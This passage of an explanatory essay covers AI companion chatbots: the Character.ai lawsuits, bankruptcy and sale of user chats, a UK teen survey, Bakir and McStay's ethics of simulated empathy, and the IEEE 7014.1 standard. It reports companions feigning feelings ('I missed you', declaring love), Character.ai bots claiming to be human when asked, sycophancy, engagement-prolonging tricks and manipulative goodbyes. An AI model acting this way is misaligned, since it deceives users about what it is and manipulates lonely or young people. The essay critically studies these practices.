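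Megan Garcia filed the lawsuit in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14. She alleged that Character.ai had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot character and had failed to protect him. The company contested the case. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, but a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true.

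Character.ai settled this case and several others in January 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. A settlement is not an admission that it did. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are using court documents from such cases to trace how unhealthy attachments develop (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). They have few other sources because most conversations with chatbots are private. The documents may show how a relationship escalated, but they come from the worst cases and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

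Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its consumer platform with an offer of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Harrison Dupré identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. As of 5 December, the platform was still running and the sales awaited approval from the bankruptcy court, which had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

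The attorneys general of 42 states had tried to block the sale because of the users' chats. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the initial $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The company says the buyer will not receive accounts or data of users under 18. Other users' chat histories will move with the platform so they can keep using it, and the company says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards.

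The sale is a clear example of the conflict of interest McStay described. People confided in their characters, and what they said became part of what a bankrupt company could sell. This could have happened even if every chatbot on the platform had behaved perfectly.

### How British teenagers use companions

Lawsuits and bankruptcies say little about ordinary use. The Emotional AI Lab has run national surveys of both adults and teenagers in the UK, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *Companions*. For the teenage survey, in November 2025, it questioned 1,009 users of AI companions aged 13 to 18. It counted general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as companions. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* gives the main results:

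| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether companions can think or understand | 56% believe they can |
| Whether companions can feel | 77% say they can't |
| Effect on human friendships | 67% none, 26% helping to make more, 7% replacing some |
| Conversations compared with those with friends | 44% less satisfying, 24% about the same, 32% more satisfying |
| Trust in companions' information and advice | 53% moderate or complete trust, 34% neutral, 13% distrust |
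| Serious matters | 52% have confided in a companion at least once, 44% would never choose an AI over a person |

The survey can't show how many British teenagers use companions, only how those users behave, because the Lab chose people who already used them. To measure how common companions are, researchers have to sample young people in general, as Gallup did.

The answers on friendship are reassuring, but they are the teenagers' own judgements, and someone slowly losing touch with friends may not notice or may not blame the chatbot. About 70 people in the sample (7%) said companions were replacing some of their friendships. Bakir warns against "moral panic" but still wants research that follows users over time, which would be needed to find out what happens to those 70.

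McStay points to the gap between thinking and feeling. He suggests that teenagers trust companions and tell them personal things because the chatbots seem to understand. Most of them don't seem to believe that companions have feelings. In the sample, 77% said companions can't feel and 52% had confided in one about something serious, so at least 29% must have done both. Zhang and colleagues recommend that companions say explicitly that they have no feelings. This may help people who believe otherwise, but many of these teenagers already knew it and confided anyway.

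## When does McStay think a machine may appear to care?

In his 2022 paper, McStay wrote that a chatbot that fakes intimacy is "effectively" a liar. By 2024 he was asking which kinds of pretence people should accept. He and five co-authors treated this as a question without an easy answer in *When is Deception OK?* (Bakir, Bennet and colleagues, 2024). That December, in the white paper *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, Bakir and McStay (2024) answered that some deception is acceptable under certain conditions.

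McStay and Bakir still credit chatbots only with weak empathy, the kind without fellow-feeling or responsibility. But McStay had moved on from asking what a chatbot's empathy lacks, as he did in 2022, and by 2024 was asking what designers may do with such a machine. By then he was chairing the group that wrote IEEE 7014.1, and a standard that banned all pretence would have been little use to anyone building a companion.

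### Superficial state deception

Bakir and McStay define deception as leading others to believe something that the deceiver doesn't believe. Since Replika presumably believes nothing, it is hard to call the chatbot a liar under this definition, and if anyone is lying, it is the company. Some of the writers they discuss don't require an intention to mislead. Sharkey and Sharkey, for example, hold that a robot deceives people if its looks or behaviour make them think it loves them, even if nobody planned this.

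For companions, the most important kind of deception is what the philosopher John Danaher calls superficial state deception, in which a machine signals an inner state or capacity that it lacks. For example, a robot might look sad when it delivers bad news. Danaher distinguishes this from hidden state deception, in which a machine conceals something it can do, as when a robot turns its head away while its sensors keep recording. A companion could do both at once by telling a user "I'm only here for you" while its software tracks his mood to decide when to offer a subscription. The message expresses a devotion that the machine lacks and distracts him from the tracking.

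Bakir and McStay start from deceptions that people accept from one another. Most people forgive a white lie, theatregoers pay for an illusion, and buyers in some markets expect the seller to name a price far above the real one. People in some sense consent to these deceptions, and Bakir and McStay use consent as a rough guide to which deceptions are acceptable from machines. They accept superficial state deception on two grounds.

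One reason McStay accepts is that appearing to care helps the user interact with the machine. Apple's voice assistant Siri makes an "uh-huh" sound that may lead the brain to treat it as a social partner, and many users thank it although they know it has no feelings. Bakir and McStay see no problem if the user goes along with this and the sound isn't used to hide some other interest.

The other is entertainment for an audience that knows what is going on. Here they draw on Coeckelbergh, who compares such illusions to a magic show in which the spectators help create the effect.

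The first of these arguments also applies to people who can't consent. Bakir and McStay give the example of Paro, a robot seal that carers use with elderly people. If a woman with dementia believes that Paro is alive, only the benefit to her can justify the illusion. But Bakir and McStay also say that vulnerable people are among the most likely to mistake simulated care for real care. Someone else then has to judge whether the deception benefits her. A nurse may make that judgment in a care home, but the company usually makes it for a companion app.

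### When pretence becomes unacceptable

Bakir and McStay list six grounds for rejecting deception by an empathic machine:

- Dishonest anthropomorphism, such as signalling that the machine can genuinely care.
- Loss of autonomy. A system that adapts to someone's emotions can steer his decisions, especially if its task is to sell or campaign.
- Damage to the value of companionship. The philosopher Mlonyeni argues that companionship is valuable because of real emotions, which a machine only performs.
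- Misplaced trust. In a study of American adults by Cohn and colleagues, people thought a language model's information was more accurate and less risky when it had a human-like voice.
- "Emotional bubbles", Mlonyeni's term for what happens when a companion mirrors a user's feelings and so seems to confirm them. The user gets no practice with people who feel differently.
- False information, which a companion can tailor to a person's mood.

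Bakir and McStay treat Mlonyeni's point about companionship as one consideration among several. If it were decisive, it would rule out almost every AI companion. They say the seriousness of a deception depends on whether it causes distress, whether the user can easily see through it, whether anyone has explained it to him and whether it makes the product more pleasant or easier to use. They add that pleasure doesn't justify taking away someone's ability to decide freely.

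Bakir and McStay hold a chatbot and its makers to a higher standard when it takes on the role of a friend, because users then expect loyalty. A customer wants a shop assistant to understand what he needs, but he doesn't expect her to put his interests first the way a friend would. A chatbot's role can change without anyone choosing it, as when a man who starts by asking for recipes is talking about his divorce a few months later. Bakir and McStay therefore want companies to keep testing these relationships after launch.

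Bakir and McStay are most cautious about children. They cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who asks whether a child finds a machine "alive enough" for a relationship, not whether the child thinks it is alive. The child may come to care about something that only mimics care. They would prohibit some uses, but they also point out that children have long played with toys as if the toys were alive, and they want designs that can benefit children.

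### Three replies

The first of Bakir and McStay's two recommendations is honesty, which they adapt from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. A system should answer accurately about itself, reveal what it is when asked, and not feign mental states or report experiences in the first person. But they let designers balance honesty against users' enjoyment, depending on whether the deception has real-world consequences or could confuse anyone about what the machine is or what it produces.

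The second recommendation is for anthropomorphic safeguards. Designers may use human-like cues because these make the system more pleasant to use, but they should recognise that lonely people are more likely to treat a machine as human. The cues must not mislead people or harm their autonomy or dignity.

Taken literally, the ban on feigning mental states would forbid the superficial state deception that Bakir and McStay accept elsewhere in the paper. A more sensible reading is that designers should avoid feigning mental states unless doing so is harmless and confuses nobody. Three invented replies to a woman telling her AI companion about a bad day at work illustrate how this might work.

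**"Uh-huh"** is acceptable. It accurately signals that the system has received her words. It may also suggest an attentive listener, but that is unlikely to change what she does.

**"That sounds hard"** is usually acceptable because it describes her day and makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings, although she may hear sympathy in it. The same words would become unacceptable if the company had tuned such replies to keep lonely people typing.

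**"I missed you today."** This is normally unacceptable because it reports a feeling the chatbot didn't have and could affect what she does, for example by making her feel guilty about going out with friends. The exception is a love story she has set up herself and knows is fiction. If she stops and asks whether it really missed her, the chatbot has to say no.

Companions produce replies like the third. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. One of their chatbots often told its user that it missed them, and once said that it loved them and wanted to send flowers.

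The problem persisted three years later. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* asking several chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Character.ai replied, "Yes, I am." Another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human", and one on Nastia said it was not quite human but felt "very much alive". A confused user who asks sincerely gets the same answer as one who is playing along, so even the Wilde chatbot's reply may be harmful, although few users would believe they had reached the real Wilde.

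### Would people still want an honest companion?

A company might object that these rules would ruin its product. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, an article in press, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) argue that a companion needs some human-likeness to do its job, because people have to trust it. They also point out that much of this human-likeness comes from language itself. A model that has learned from human conversations sounds human even if nobody designed it to, and its developers may not be able to control this fully. Teo and colleagues presume that the benefits and harms both increase with human-likeness, so designers may not be able to remove the harms and keep all the benefits.

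But many people want things from a companion that don't require false feelings. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that in the Lab's survey of British teenagers, the most common reason for using a companion was to get advice, and only about 5% mentioned romance or sex. A chatbot can remember a user's job interview and ask how it went without claiming to have worried about it. Someone who wants a girlfriend would lose more, because the chatbot could declare its love only as an acknowledged fiction. Replika would have to drop a slogan it has used, "The AI companion who cares", but could still have many of the same conversations with its users.

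Some critics reject even a limited pretence of care. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people who imagine a relationship with a robot deceive themselves and violate a duty to see the world as it is. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather call simulated empathy the opposite of empathy, because it triggers social responses in the brain when nobody at the other end is in tune with the person. Monti and colleagues argue that companions risk dehumanising their users by drawing out their emotions and attention without being able to give anything back.

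Bakir and McStay think that critics who worry about mutuality can go too far and condemn deceptions that people consent to. This is a good reply to Sparrow, because a woman who enjoys a love story without believing it still sees the world as it is. It is weaker against the other critics, whose objections don't depend on her believing anything false. Monti and colleagues knew how language models work, but they caught themselves wondering whether Replika meant what it said, and one had to resist calling it "she".

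Three academics using a 2023 version of one app can't show how common this is or whether it does harm. But their experience suggests that knowing the truth doesn't fully protect people, which is a problem for an argument that relies on audiences knowing it. Still, the critics' position is too broad if it covers every false sign of attention. It would mean that Siri wrongs people each time it says "uh-huh", which is hard to believe.

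### IEEE 7014.1

McStay's working group turned these concerns into guidance for designers, IEEE 7014.1-2026. It comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. The guidance covers emulated empathy in general-purpose AI products that companies market as partners, companions, co-pilots, agents or assistants (IEEE, 2026), so it applies to products like ChatGPT as well as to Replika. It extends IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard mainly about systems that read faces and other biometric signals.

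IEEE's standards board approved the 55-page document on 12 February 2026, and IEEE published it on 12 June. Around 70 people worked on it, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. The document is a "recommended practice", so no company has to follow it. Its 29 recommendations cover a product from first concept to withdrawal. McStay quotes the document's term for the central harm, the "blurring of strong and weak empathy", which happens when users believe a companion understands emotion as a person does.

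The Lab's summary and McStay's article give these as some of the main requests:

| Subject | What designers should do |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Explain weak empathy when someone starts using the product, repeat this in long sessions and mark replies that simulate support |
| Dependency | Detect early signs of it, and design for wellbeing instead of time spent in the app |
| Flattery | Avoid sycophancy and tricks that prolong use |
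| Children | Build in protection for them and for other vulnerable users |
| Crises | Steer distressed users towards human help |

The standard also covers ghostbots, privacy, and intimate and sexual interaction, including consent and age checks.

Some of these requests are in tension. To detect early dependency, a company has to monitor how often someone returns, what he confides and how his mood changes, but it could use the same information to keep him attached. The request to respect intimate data is therefore especially important, because the safeguard is only as good as the limits on what else the company does with that information.

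### The case for soft law

Soft law means standards and guidance that aren't legally binding. In *Emulated Empathy*, his 2025 paper on the standard, McStay argued for using soft law alongside regulation, not in place of it. One reason is that legislation can miss empathy that nobody deliberately built.

In *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy*, McStay and Bakir (2025) discuss the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on emotion recognition reflect criticism of systems that reduce feelings to labels and read them from people's faces. They point out that empathy can also be incidental to how a system works. Xiaoice's engineers gave it a classifier for users' emotions, but a general-purpose assistant might respond to "Dad died on Tuesday" with condolences because people do so in the text it learned from, without needing a separate component to label the user as sad.

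McStay and Bakir conclude that soft law can complement legislation when the problems are subtle, when guidance has to anticipate new technology and when developers need detailed advice. Teo and colleagues find a similar gap in the AI Act, arguing that people can become vulnerable through their conversations with a companion, whereas the law tends to rely on identifying vulnerable groups in advance.

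The lack of intention makes it harder to say who is deceiving whom. But it stops excusing a company once its staff know that lonely people are treating the assistant as a friend, because leaving it unchanged is then a decision.

### Intimate functionality

The phrase "intimate functionality" comes from *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, an announcement by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 15 June 2026. Ministers said they would require "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or role-play, to set a minimum age of 18, and would restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots.

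In July, McStay pointed out that nobody had yet defined "intimate functionality". He proposed that a system has it when its makers designed it to appear to care, although it doesn't. Because this definition depends on a system's design, it can cover a general-purpose assistant as well as a girlfriend app. He argues that a rule about sexual role-play would miss most of what teenagers do, since 78% of the companion users in the Lab's survey used ChatGPT.

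McStay also reports that the Lab screened 1,279 teenagers to find AI companion users, and only 270 had not used one. That puts use at about 79%, by the survey's broad definition.

McStay's definition identifies the design feature that worries him, but it is too broad to use for deciding what to ban. He says that every general-purpose assistant "tuned to sound warm" has this feature. A ban could stop a homework assistant from telling a 17-year-old, "Well done, I know that was tough." He acknowledges that empathic design is extraordinarily hard to define in a statute. The white paper's test could narrow the rule to designs that confuse people or have real-world consequences, but a regulator would then need a way to measure confusion.

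Some American states already have binding rules. California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and New York requires regular reminders that the user is talking to a program that can't feel human emotion. McStay calls this "an emulated-empathy disclosure in all but name". The two laws cover less than the standard does, but as passed in 2025, California's lets injured users sue and New York's lets the attorney general seek penalties. A reminder has limits, though, if the chatbot can still imply that it has feelings by saying "I missed you" soon afterward.

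Britain's new restrictions were not yet in force in early December 2026. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), the government planned to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of the year and implement the changes in spring 2027.

### Can a voluntary standard restrain companies?

The companies that profit most from attachment have the least reason to follow a voluntary standard. If one app stops saying "I missed you" and its rival carries on, some lonely customers may move to the rival. A binding rule would apply to both apps. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to say they would quit, which gives companies some reason to restrain themselves, but less reason to avoid a pretence that users enjoy.

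McStay accepts much of this objection. He writes that a standard "counts for little until regulators give it teeth" by citing it in codes of practice, purchasing requirements or compliance guidance. The Lab also suggests that courts could use it as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. In a case like the one against Character.ai, a court might compare the company's conduct with the standard. But the Lab tells companies that following the standard helps reduce their legal risk. A company might adopt the easiest parts, such as a notice at sign-up, and point to them in court while still rewarding its model for longer chats.

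Regulators have shown interest. The Emotional AI Lab lists McStay's evidence in 2026 to two parliamentary groups, his talk on companions at the British regulator Ofcom and his keynote at an event involving the Dutch data protection authority. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published on 24 November, presents the regulator's own research on companions. None of this shows that a company has changed its product to meet the standard or that a regulator has required one to do so. The standard had been out for less than five months when Phillips asked the chatbots whether they were human, and Character.ai's replies failed to meet the standard's most basic provision, that a chatbot be honest that the user is talking to a machine.
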